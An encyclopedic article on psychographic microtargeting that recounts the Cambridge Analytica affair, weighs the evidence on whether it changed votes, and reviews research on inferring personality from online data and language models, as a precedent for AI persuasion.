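# Psychographic microtargeting by human campaigns as a precedent for AI influence

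## What is psychographic microtargeting, and why is it compared with AI influence?

Psychographic microtargeting is the practice of inferring people's psychological traits from data about them, then showing each person a message expected to persuade someone with those traits. Commercial advertisers and political campaigns have both tried it. It became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used Facebook data for political advertising around 2016. It now comes up regularly in discussions of how much AI systems could influence people by using detailed information about them.

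Microtargeting, a broader term, means using several data points about each person to choose which message they receive. The data need not be psychological. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) gives the example of a party that promotes family aid to families and student benefits to students. In *Persuasive Political Targeting* (2023), the political scientist James Druckman traces the underlying idea to Andrew Jackson's 1828 presidential campaign, which sent committee members through Ohio to find out what voters wanted and whom they identified with. In 1948, Harry Truman sent observers ahead of his campaign train so that he could speak to local worries at each stop. In 1980, Ronald Reagan's team used private polls to work out which of his positions to stress to high earners and which to born-again Christians. Online data later allowed campaigns to target individuals rather than towns or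 blocs of voters.

### Targeting, tailoring and personality

Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, distinguishes tailoring from targeting, which people conflate in everyday speech. Tailoring is writing a message to appeal to a particular audience, while targeting is delivering a message only to its intended audience. A campaign can target without tailoring by posting one leaflet to every household in a marginal district, or tailor without targeting by writing a speech to appeal to pensioners and broadcasting it to the whole country. Druckman instead reserves "targeting" for cases where some feature of the message, its source or its setting matches a feature of the receiver, so the marginal-district leaflet would not count. Psychologists such as Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, use "personalized persuasion"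 for messages that suit the receiver's psychological profile.

Psychographic data describe a person's personality, values or motives, whereas demographic data describe characteristics such as age, sex and income. The standard measure of personality is the Big Five, which scores people on five scales: openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). The scores normally come from a questionnaire. They are continuous, and most people score near the middle, so "extravert" and "introvert" are labels for the two sides of a scale rather than separate types of people.

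Suppose a city is about to vote on building a tram line. A campaign for the tram might tell extraverts, "Friday night, the whole city out, and nobody has to drive home. Bring your friends and vote yes." It might tell introverts, "A window seat, your own thoughts, and no traffic to fight. Vote yes." Only the appeal differs between the two messages. For an extravert, the first message is matched and the second is mismatched.

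### Five steps that all have to work

To benefit from those two advertisements, the tram campaign has to collect data about the city's residents, infer from it who is extraverted, write one message that suits extraverts and another that suits introverts, and deliver each to the right people. The messages then have to change what those people do on voting day.

*Democracy disrupted?* (2018), a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), documented how parties handle the earlier steps. For data, the parties started with the electoral register, which lists the names and addresses of roughly 40 million voters. They added answers from doorstep canvassing and bought lifestyle information from marketing firms such as Experian. Labour told the ICO that it had used Emma's Diary, an advice service for pregnant women. For inference, all three main parties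 had used software to guess people's ethnicity and age from their names, though the parties doubted how useful the guesses were. A personality score is a similar guess, about something a name reveals even less well. For delivery, parties could upload email addresses to Facebook, which matched them to user accounts, or decide which doors to knock on.

The last step is the hardest to observe. A person may like an advertisement, or even report a new opinion right after seeing it, and still vote as before. Campaigns also get less feedback than companies do, as David Rand, an MIT professor who studies political persuasion, told MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. A company that advertises widgets on Facebook gets good feedback on who bought one and can keep adjusting its targeting, but a political campaign seldom gets reliable information on how anyone voted,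 so it has little evidence for correcting its earlier guesses.

The ICO's definition of micro-targeting follows nearly the same sequence but ends at delivery, and the regulator said it had not tried to establish whether the techniques work. It did treat the parties' heavy spending on targeted advertising as a sign of the techniques' potential. That is weak evidence, since the spending reflects the results campaigners hoped for, whether or not they got them.

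### Measuring what targeting adds

Researchers measure persuasion by randomly assigning some people to see a message and others not to, then comparing outcomes between the groups. The difference the message causes is called the treatment effect. Random assignment matters because people who come across an advertisement in ordinary life usually differ from those who do not. If 52% of residents assigned to see a tram advertisement support the tram, compared with 50% of those assigned not to see it, the treatment effect is two percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. Relative claims can make a small difference sound larger. An advertisement that is "50% more effective" than this one has an effect of three percentage points.

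Targeting can only help if there is effect heterogeneity, meaning that a given message moves some people more than others, and if the best message also differs from person to person. If extraverts respond more strongly than introverts to every advertisement, but the same one works best on both, the campaign should send that one to everybody. The invented figures below show a case where the best message does differ. They give the rise in support for the tram, in percentage points, in a city split evenly between extraverts and introverts.

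| What the campaign sends | Extraverts | Introverts | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively advertisement to everyone | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Quiet advertisement to everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Matched advertisement to each person | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Mismatched advertisement to each person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matching achieved a gain of 3.5 points compared with no advertisement and 2.5 points compared with mismatched advertisements. A campaign without personality data would test both versions and send the whole city the lively one, which does better on average, for a gain of 2.5 points over no advertisement. The personality data therefore added one point. This is the return to targeting, the extra persuasion beyond what the single best message achieves, and it is the figure that matters to anyone deciding whether the data are worth having or fearing.

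The one-point gain also assumes that the campaign judges every resident's personality correctly. If it sorts only 70% of them correctly, the other 30% get the mismatched advertisement and the gain falls to a quarter of a point. At 60%, targeting works no better than sending everyone the lively version.

Comparing targeted advertisements with randomly chosen ones is more accurate but still overstates the benefit of targeting, as Jacobs-Harukawa explains. A model that picks an advertisement for each person will tend to pick strong advertisements more often. Some of its advantage over random choice therefore comes from "better advertisements", and the rest from "better allocations", meaning that each person gets the right one. A campaign could find better advertisements through focus groups, without using personal data. An experiment by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues avoids this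 problem. According to MIT News, the researchers first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people. They then randomly assigned over 5,000 others to see the advertisement that had performed best, one picked at random, one that a statistical model chose for them, or only basic information about the policy.

Whether tailoring a message appears to help can depend on what the tailored message is compared with. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write political messages for individual readers from facts such as their age and party. On support for NATO, messages fitted to the reader's true attributes moved opinion by 5.62 points relative to a control group, while messages fitted to false attributes moved it by only 0.96. The correctly tailored messages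 were therefore nearly six times as strong as the incorrectly tailored ones, but they were almost three points weaker than a message GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader, which moved opinion by 8.37 points. NATO is the clearest case of the four issues studied; on the other three, the difference between true and false attributes was not statistically significant.

Published headline figures also depend on the baseline. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) estimated how many more people out of 100,000 would find a political advertisement persuasive if it suited their personality. The estimate was 2,490 when the baseline was a typical degree of mismatch, and 11,405 when it was the worst possible match. Neither estimate used the single best advertisement as the baseline.

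### Two arguments about AI

A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to predict a new one. Human microtargeting is the obvious candidate for predicting whether AI systems with fine-grained models of individuals will be far more influential than broad messaging, but people draw opposite lessons from it.

One argument is that more detailed AI models of people will add little, because human microtargeting had little effect despite the fear it aroused. Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at Oxford, writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that critics dismissed the claims about Cambridge Analytica as marketing hype at the time, that later research largely agreed with them, and that the same myth is now repeated about AI. In *Don't Panic Yet*, he and Sacha Altay accept that generative AI removes one real obstacle, the cost of writing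 a separate message for every voter, but they argue that others remain. Data on individuals are patchy, quickly out of date and in many countries legally restricted. Personalized messages still have to reach voters on platforms that charge for delivery and where attention is scarce. Campaign strategists often overrule their own models on gut feeling, and voters dislike advertisements that seem to know too much about them. Most importantly, they argue, political views are hard to change by any means.

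Evidence on how much people differ in their responses to political ads supports this side. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The effects were small regardless of who saw the ads. If people respond alike, even a perfect psychological profile would not help a persuader tailor messages to them.

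The opposing argument is that human microtargeting was crude, so its weakness is poor evidence about AI. According to Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, it was limited by the labour of profiling people and writing for each of them, and by a format that allowed no dialogue. Language models may lift all of these limits. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, told Kellogg Insight, in *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), that AI makes possible "the industrialization of influence", with every person facing something like a salesman who knows all there is to know about them. Druckman observes that the studies that found uniform responses used general messages, not ones written for a particular kind of receiver, and checked only a handful of basic characteristics. He reads them as evidence about unmatched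 messages, which leaves open how people respond when campaigns do match messages to receivers.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the AI safety community, makes a more radical form of this argument. It accepts most of the sceptics' premises: the impact of persuasion through social media is probably overblown, and evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. But it argues that campaigns have lacked hours of personal attention rather than data. Friends and partners probably shape a person's views far more than any canvasser does, and an AI companion or assistant in daily use might come to resemble an opinionated spouse. If so, the evidence from thirty-second advertisements concerns a different activity.

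Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts's GPT-4 experiment had tailored its messages to simple demographics rather than rich psychological traits, so a null result was to be expected. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their experiment did not rule out gains from AI personalization. But they found the objection puzzling, because party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the information available to real campaigns.

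Both sides could accept that past gains were small and still disagree about which step failed. A better model of each person might help if campaigns guessed personalities badly or wrote clumsy messages, but it would not help if they guessed well and people responded much alike, or hardly at all. Election results cannot settle this, because a campaign that misjudged every voter would get the same votes as one that judged them all correctly but influenced nobody.

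## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and is there evidence that it changed votes?

Cambridge Analytica bought personality scores for about 30 million American voters and worked for two candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Nobody has published a measurement of how many votes it changed, if any. British investigators seized many files and emails showing how the firm collected data and guessed at traits. The only evidence of its effect on voters is the firm's boasts, the recollections of people who dealt with it, and the opinions of experts.

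### From a psychology lab to the voter files

Cambridge Analytica was the American arm of SCL Group, a British contractor that had worked for the UK and US militaries. Robert Mercer, an American billionaire, funded it and made Steve Bannon, who later ran Donald Trump's campaign, its vice president. This account comes from the *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018) by Christopher Wylie, who directed research for SCL and Cambridge Analytica from mid-2013 to late 2014 and became the main whistleblower. He told the senators that Cambridge Analytica had no employees of its own and that SCL's staff did the work. This is why most accounts use the two names largely interchangeably.

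Early in 2014 Wylie met Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Two other researchers, David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski, had already built a model that predicted personality from the pages people "liked" on Facebook. At first all three proposed to do the job together. According to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), the other two asked for $500,000, which SCL thought unreasonable for models with no commercial record. Kogan took over the data collection and the modelling. He and a colleague set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL in June 2014.

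Qualtrics, a survey firm, recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 participants, who each earned three or four dollars for filling in a personality questionnaire and logging in to Facebook through Kogan's app. The app copied their likes, along with the likes and basic details of any friends whose privacy settings allowed it. GSR used the participants' data to learn which likes went with which questionnaire scores, then used those patterns to predict the personalities of the friends, who had not taken the questionnaire. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people.

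Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would restrict apps' access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps a year before the change applied to them. The ICO (2020) wrote in its closing letter to Parliament that Kogan applied that May to extend his access for research purposes. Facebook refused because this would breach its terms, but it left the app running, and GSR continued to collect data.

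The ICO and most of the press call the app thisisyourdigitallife. Kogan told British MPs that this was the name of a later version, which only a few hundred people used and whose data never reached SCL.

SCL received its personality scores in two batches. In late 2014, GSR sent names, locations and predicted personalities for people in 11 states. SCL then asked for the other states, and in early 2015 it received a larger but less detailed set, which also recorded whether each person had liked any of about 500 pages chosen by SCL. Likes of those pages made up about 4% of each friend's likes, and Kogan maintained that SCL never had the rest. SCL paid the survey firm about $800,000 for the first batch and GSR £230,000 for the second. In total, SCL received about 30 million profiles of American voters, while the widely cited figure of 87 million counts everyone whose data the app may have collected.

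### The midterms, Cruz and Trump

SCL first used its American operation in the 2014 midterm elections. It commissioned AggregateIQ, a small Canadian software company, to build Ripon, a tool that helped campaigns organise canvassing door to door, by telephone and by email. In October AggregateIQ also placed online advertisements, some of them on Facebook, for SCL's clients. SCL can have used Kogan's profiles for only a little of this work, because the four batches GSR had delivered that autumn covered about 2.1 million voters, a small fraction of the American electorate.

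The firm next worked for Senator Ted Cruz in the presidential primaries. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, explained the method in a September 2016 talk, which Hersh (2018) later critiqued in detail for the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*. The firm began with people who would probably vote but whose choice the campaign could not predict. Its models scored this group as very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness and slightly conscientious. It then narrowed the list to those it expected to care about gun rights, and wrote them a message about guns in a style meant to suit that personality. This is what psychographic microtargeting normally means, although the firm used personality last, to choose the message's style, after it had used turnout, party leaning and issue to choose the recipients and the topic.

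After Cruz dropped out, the firm moved to Trump's campaign. Its work there is much less clear, and the people involved disagree about whether personality played any part in it.

Facebook learned of the data transfer in December 2015 and suspended the app. In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate stating that SCL had destroyed everything it had received from Kogan. The story became widely known only in March 2018, when the Observer and Guardian, the New York Times and Channel 4 News published Wylie's account. ICO officers searched the firm's London offices through the night of 23 March and took away servers, including some that staff had disconnected from the company's systems. The company stopped trading within weeks. In June Nix admitted to MPs that it had received data from Kogan's company. Research Live (2018) reported that this contradicted what he had told them in February.

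In the UK, the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 and successfully prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an order to give an American professor the data it held on him. After the ICO referred the conduct of SCL's companies to the Insolvency Service, Nix was banned from serving as a company director for seven years. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission and $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Kint, 2026, *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*).

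### What investigators found on the servers

Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, closed the inquiry with the October 2020 letter. Her staff had examined 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct from them how the firm processed personal data. Some devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures would not talk. Even so, the letter is the best technical account of the firm's work.

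Most of what SCL held was ordinary commercial data. The ICO found evidence of these holdings, among others, as of September 2015:

| Data set | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files (L2 and DataTrust) | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data (Acxiom and Infogroup) | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data (DataTrust) | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
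| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

SCL advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration, and the totals in the table support that view. A voter who appeared in every row would have about 4,100 data points, and one who appeared only in the first two rows would have 550. These totals could be too low, because the ICO had no complete list of the data sets. Only ten of the data points came from psychographic inventories, and those covered fewer than one in seven of the 230 million adults.

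SCL matched Kogan's records to its own by name, date of birth and location. A finished entry might include a person's voter number, address, age and predicted personality, along with scores for how often they voted and whether they leaned Republican. The firm then ran further models to score partisanship and other characteristics, using likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". It used the scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target.

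SCL's analysts built their models mostly with free, widely used software libraries such as scikit. They tried different model types and settings on each data set and kept the combination that predicted best. Denham saw no proprietary technology in this work. That has little bearing on whether the advertisements worked, although critics have made much of it. Banks and hospitals use the same libraries, and a standard method applied to good data can predict very well.

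More importantly, she found that the models had some success with people whose data SCL had used to build them, but that their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". A model that draws on hundreds of likes can pick up coincidences in its original sample, such as a page that happened to be popular with a few dozen anxious participants, and these do not hold for other people. Nearly all the voters SCL wanted to reach were outside that sample. The ICO gave no accuracy figure, but it found internal messages in which staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between what the firm was doing and what its leaders said in public.

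The Brexit referendum was the original reason for the inquiry. Denham concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in it, because the data SCL received from him covered registered voters in the United States. The firm had done a limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union, but had taken the work no further. AggregateIQ worked for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, and used Facebook's standard tools. These included "lookalike audiences", which let an advertiser upload a list of people so that Facebook can find others who resemble them.

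Denham wrote that the evidence had confirmed and reinforced her earlier reports, although some readers took the letter as an acquittal. Her office enforces data-protection law, so it investigated how SCL obtained and handled personal data and whether someone else could do the same. It did not measure persuasion, and could not have done so from the servers' contents without some record of how voters responded.

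The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) stated that SCL used some of Kogan's data to target voters during the 2016 presidential campaign. By 2020 the ICO only suspected this, and wrote that it could not determine whether any specific part of the data went into any specific part of a campaign. It did find evidence that SCL had applied similar models, including ones based on predicted personality, to data from the Republican National Committee. Personality modelling therefore probably continued beyond the Cruz campaign, but this doesn't show that the resulting scores were used to target advertisements.

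### The case that it worked

Wylie told the senators that the firm looked for "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" in small groups of Americans and sent them material designed to bring out neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. To those who doubted that profiling works, he pointed to peer-reviewed papers and to a Facebook patent application for inferring personality from users' activity. The patent application shows only that Facebook thought the idea was worth protecting. The papers are stronger evidence, since they include studies of predicting personality from likes and experiments with Facebook advertising, but they report what other people achieved with other data.

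By his own account, he also never worked directly on an American campaign, and he left about two years before Trump's election. He therefore has first-hand knowledge of how the firm built its data, but not of what it did in 2016.

His most specific allegation does not depend on personality. He testified that the firm offered American clients a service called "voter disengagement", that he had seen internal documents mentioning it, and that he understood its aim was to discourage African Americans from voting. In September 2020 Channel 4 News reported on a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign that covered almost 200 million Americans. The database sorted voters in the battleground states into groups, including one labeled "Deterrence" that contained 3.5 million Black Americans. Trump's campaign dismissed the report.

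A campaign that labels people in this way presumably means to treat them differently, and keeping a likely opponent at home is easier than converting one. Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University who has studied campaign databases, thinks better data have improved campaigns' ability to influence turnout, because past voting is on the public record and campaigns can check whether their methods worked. His doubts about Cambridge Analytica concern persuasion, so they don't rule out the possibility that it helped deter people from voting. But campaigns can identify likely Democrats who might stay at home by their race, age, neighbourhood and voting history, and they had that information before anyone used Facebook likes to infer personality. If the tactic worked, it is evidence for demographic targeting rather than psychographic targeting. Black turnout did fall in 2016, but Barack Obama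 was no longer on the ballot, as he had been at the previous two elections, and the label in the database doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, the campaign caused.

SCL had boasted of something similar abroad. In a sales pitch shown in the 2019 documentary *The Great Hack*, Nix described "Do So", a youth movement in Trinidad and Tobago that presented not voting in the 2010 election as resistance. He said that young Afro-Caribbean people stayed at home while young Indo-Trinidadians voted as their parents told them to, and that this swung a close election by about six points. In fact, the coalition that stood to benefit won 29 of the 41 seats and led the popular vote by about 20 points. Nix gave the six-point figure while trying to win new clients, and no comparison supported it.

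### The case that it did not

Kogan, who made the scores, has been their harshest critic. He told MPs that GSR got all five traits right for about 1% of people and all five wrong for about 6%. If errors on the five traits were independent, these figures would mean GSR got any one trait right for only about 40% of people. He said the scores were more accurate than random guessing but less accurate than assuming that everyone was average on every trait.

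In June 2018, Kogan told another Senate committee that there was "almost no chance" the data could have helped a political campaign, and that he had seen no evidence that Trump's campaign used it to target voters (*Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, 2018). Gizmodo reported that he added at the hearing, "This is science fiction." He also argued that the project made little sense because Facebook's advertising tools already gave companies a better way to reach people by personality. This counts more against Cambridge Analytica's purchase of the data than against the technique, since it implies that any advertiser could have targeted people by personality more effectively without the apparently stolen data.

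Kogan had reasons to play down his work. He faced public fury for helping to manipulate an election, and his offence would seem smaller if the scores were worthless. SCL acted as if it was satisfied with them. It ordered more after receiving the first scores, and in 2015 it discussed running its own version of the survey. It may have believed in the product, or it may have thought that clients would. But the ICO's findings about accuracy and internal doubts support Kogan's account, and the ICO had no stake in his reputation.

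Hersh's objections would hold even if the scores had been somewhat better. He began with Nix's definition of a persuadable voter as someone who will vote but whose choice the campaign cannot predict. That definition describes what the campaign doesn't know, and has almost nothing to do with whether the voter is open to changing their mind. A list based on it would include a committed Republican with an unusual profile and omit a wavering voter who looked like a typical Democrat. Openness to persuasion also depends on the message, who delivers it and when, so an accurate list may be useless two months later.

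In the campaign models Hersh had studied, 25 to 30% of predictions about which voters were Black or Hispanic were wrong, even though race is stable and names and addresses give strong clues to it. He expected predictions of personality to be much worse. In experiments with Brian Schaffner, Hersh found that voters penalised candidates for appeals aimed at groups the voters did not belong to, and that these losses often cancelled out the gains among people the campaign had identified correctly. Those appeals were to religious, racial and issue groups. The penalty for misjudging personality might be smaller, because a message in a style that suits introverts is less conspicuous than one that addresses the reader as an evangelical.

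He also doubted that extra data would add much to what campaigns already had. Boat owners tend to be Republicans, but a campaign that knows a man is 55, white and living in a wealthy Republican town by the sea can already guess his party without knowing that he owns a boat. Facebook data might be an exception in states that do not register voters by party, where people's stated ideology would help a campaign find its own supporters and get them to vote, but this doesn't involve personality.

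Hersh told the committee that his scepticism came with "a high degree of uncertainty", because the public did not know what the firm had done. Campaign staff knew more, and most of what they told reporters was unflattering. In March 2017, a year before the scandal, the *New York Times* reported that in an early test for the Cruz campaign, more than half of the Oklahoma voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. The campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. The firm's executives admitted to the *Times* that they had not used psychographics for Trump. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that October that he did not think the technique worked.

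None of these people was a neutral judge, since losing campaigns look for contractors to blame and winning ones like to keep the credit. The executives' admission is harder to discount because it went against the firm's commercial interest. It is also hard to reconcile with the ICO's evidence that personality models were applied to Republican National Committee data, unless SCL built the models and the Trump campaign never ran advertisements based on them. The Oklahoma result is the closest these accounts come to a test, but it tested the firm's ability to recognise a supporter, which is easier than changing someone's mind.

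### Court cases and the missing control group

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, is still paying for the affair. In April 2026 a Delaware court approved a $190 million settlement of a shareholder suit against Meta's directors, which had gone to trial in July 2025 and stopped after one day of testimony, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). In August, Kint reported, Meta agreed to pay $459.3 million to 46 states and two territories. New Mexico had sued alone, and in October a judge there ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, which Meta will appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

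The size of these sums reflects what Facebook told its users, not what Cambridge Analytica did to voters, and no court had to decide whether an advertisement had influenced anyone. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that the New Mexico judge based the penalty on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, and that Meta's lawyer argued the state had never shown that any resident relied on them.

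Cambridge Analytica could have tested whether its advertisements changed votes. It had lists of named voters, so it could have randomly left one voter in ten off each list and surveyed both groups after the advertisements had run. Hersh pointed out that either the firm or Facebook could have tested the strategy by experiment, and that as far as he knew neither had publicly reported such evidence. The best-known internal review is a 27-page presentation on the Trump campaign, which the Guardian published in March 2018. It described about 10,000 different advertisements and billions of views. Those figures show how widely the advertisements were delivered but don't measure their effect on voters.

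The election results fit almost any account of the firm's influence, because there is no comparison group of voters who didn't see its advertisements. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of fewer than 80,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. An effect far too small for a poll to detect could have decided those states, but so could many other things that happened in the campaign. Cruz won the Iowa caucuses with the firm's help and then lost the nomination, and nobody knows how he would have done in Iowa or the later primaries without Cambridge Analytica.

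## How accurately can personality be inferred from online data?

Computer models that infer personality from Facebook Likes, posts and other online traces do better than guessing, but they misjudge a large share of individuals. Their predictions usually correlate with people's questionnaire scores at between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means the predictions carry no information about the scores and 1 means the two line up exactly. At 0.4, a model puts more than a third of people on the wrong side of the average for a trait.

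### From Likes to a personality score

The usual method is to train a model on people who have taken a personality questionnaire, so that it learns which Likes or words go with which scores, and then use it to predict the scores of people who have not taken one. Aleksandr Kogan's company used this method for Cambridge Analytica.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) made the method famous with *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They had data on 58,466 Americans who had volunteered through myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people psychological tests. The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 otherwise. Most entries were 0, so they compressed the columns into 100 components, each of which captures a pattern of Likes that tend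 to occur together. They then used regression to find a weight for each component for each trait. A person's predicted openness, for example, is the weighted sum of their 100 component values. To test the model on new people, the researchers split the sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the scores of the tenth, and repeated this for each part.

The predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three traits. Only some of the links made intuitive sense. For example, people who liked "Hello Kitty" tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness. Even a single Like carried some information, and each further Like added less than the one before.

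Likes predicted age and political party much better than personality. The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. This is not the share of all users whose party it classified correctly. A campaign with access to someone's Likes would learn more about their party than about their personality.

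Questionnaires are imperfect measures too. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes predicted a person's score almost as well as an earlier sitting of the same test did. Kosinski and colleagues presented this as a success for Likes, but it also reflects a weak test, which had only 20 questions for all five traits. A weak test makes the model look less accurate than it is, because some of the apparent errors come from the test. The standard correction, which assumes that the model's errors and the test's errors are unrelated, divides the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. For openness, where the reliability is 0.50, this raises the correlation from 0.43 to about 0.61. The test was more reliable for the other traits, so the correction is smaller. For extraversion, it raises the correlation from 0.40 to roughly 0.45.

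The volunteers were not typical voters. Their average age was about 26, 62% of them were women, and all had chosen to use a personality app. Like Cambridge Analytica's models, this one would probably do worse on the wider electorate.

### Computers, friends and spouses

The claim that a computer knows you better than your spouse comes from a follow-up study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality test. Some invited friends or relatives to rate their personality on a ten-question form. The computer's judgments, based only on Facebook Likes, had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge news release about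 the study, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse.

The average user had about 227 Likes at the time, so for most people a spouse still judged personality more accurately than the model did. The comparison also slightly favoured the model, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce questionnaire scores, while friends answered ten questions with no feedback on how their earlier answers compared with the volunteer's own.

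Later evidence reverses the 2015 study's ranking and finds human judges more accurate than computers. Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, pooled separate bodies of research on human and computer judges. Human judges' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.38 for neuroticism, the lowest trait, and 0.57 for openness, the highest. Computer predictions averaged 0.30 over 42 studies. The friends in the 2015 study were therefore about as accurate as human judges usually are, while the computer was unusually accurate.

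Other meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have put the computers' accuracy in the same region or lower:

| Meta-analysis | Data | Correlation with questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|
| Azucar and colleagues, 2018 | Social media | 0.29 (agreeableness) to 0.40 (extraversion) |
| Marengo and Montag, 2020 | Facebook | 0.34 |
| Hinds and Joinson, 2024 | Many kinds of digital data | 0.30 |
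| Perla and colleagues, 2026 | Digital footprints | about 0.22 |

*Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found that predictions improved when models also used demographic information. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) found the same. Age and sex are related to personality, so they help a model predict it. But campaigns usually know people's age and sex already, so part of the accuracy in these studies comes from information they would have anyway.

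Marengo and Montag's 23 studies were also not fully independent, since 17 of them used data from the same app, myPersonality. Results from small samples varied widely. Two analyses of another Facebook data set, each with fewer than 200 people, reported correlations for openness of 0.65 and −0.35. Marengo and Montag concluded that the predictions were too inaccurate for assessing individuals but might be useful for describing groups. Advertising falls somewhere between these two uses, because advertisers can tolerate many mistakes about individuals if they are right often enough to improve the average response.

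The lowest and most recent estimate comes from Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026). *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance, or spread, in people's personality scores. Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, while a correlation of 0.40 would correspond to 16%. The paper also found that differences in reported accuracy came mainly from how rigorous a study was, and much less from the kind of model or data it used. If this is right, some of the higher figures in older studies came from lenient testing, and better models would have helped less than those figures imply.

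### Inferring personality from what people read

People choose to make their likes and posts visible. Reading leaves fewer public traces, although the platforms that host the text can record it. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested how much reading reveals about personality in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*. They aimed to build a tool that could warn people when a message seemed designed for their personality.

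Researchers recruited 1,105 members of fiction-writing communities on Reddit, gave them a Big Five personality questionnaire, and trained a model to predict their scores from their comments. Its predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.33 on average. They then used the model to score 10,050 other users from their comments, and trained a second model to predict those scores from a story each user had read and commented on favourably.

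The second model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.13 with the first model's guesses. When the researchers compared its predictions with the questionnaire scores of 939 of the original participants, the average correlation fell to 0.05, and only the correlations for neuroticism and openness were distinguishable from zero. Relying on guesses instead of real scores had let errors build up from one model to the next. The result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, even though the test was hard. The second model learned from only one story per person, and a platform that recorded years of reading would have far more data.

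### What language models infer

A large language model such as GPT-4 removes the first stage of the old method. It has already been trained on enormous amounts of text by and about people, so a user can paste in someone's posts and ask for five trait scores. Kogan's company needed more than 200,000 paid participants before it could score anyone, whereas a campaign today needs none. This saves a lot of money and effort, but it is much less clear whether the scores are more accurate than those from the older models.

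The first tests of large language models gave results similar to those of earlier methods. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer personality from Facebook posts without any training examples. The correlations with self-reports were between 0.29 and 0.33. Piastra and Catellani obtained correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 from written text with ChatGPT, and found that the model's stated confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy. This would make it hard for a campaign to use that confidence to decide who should receive tailored messages.

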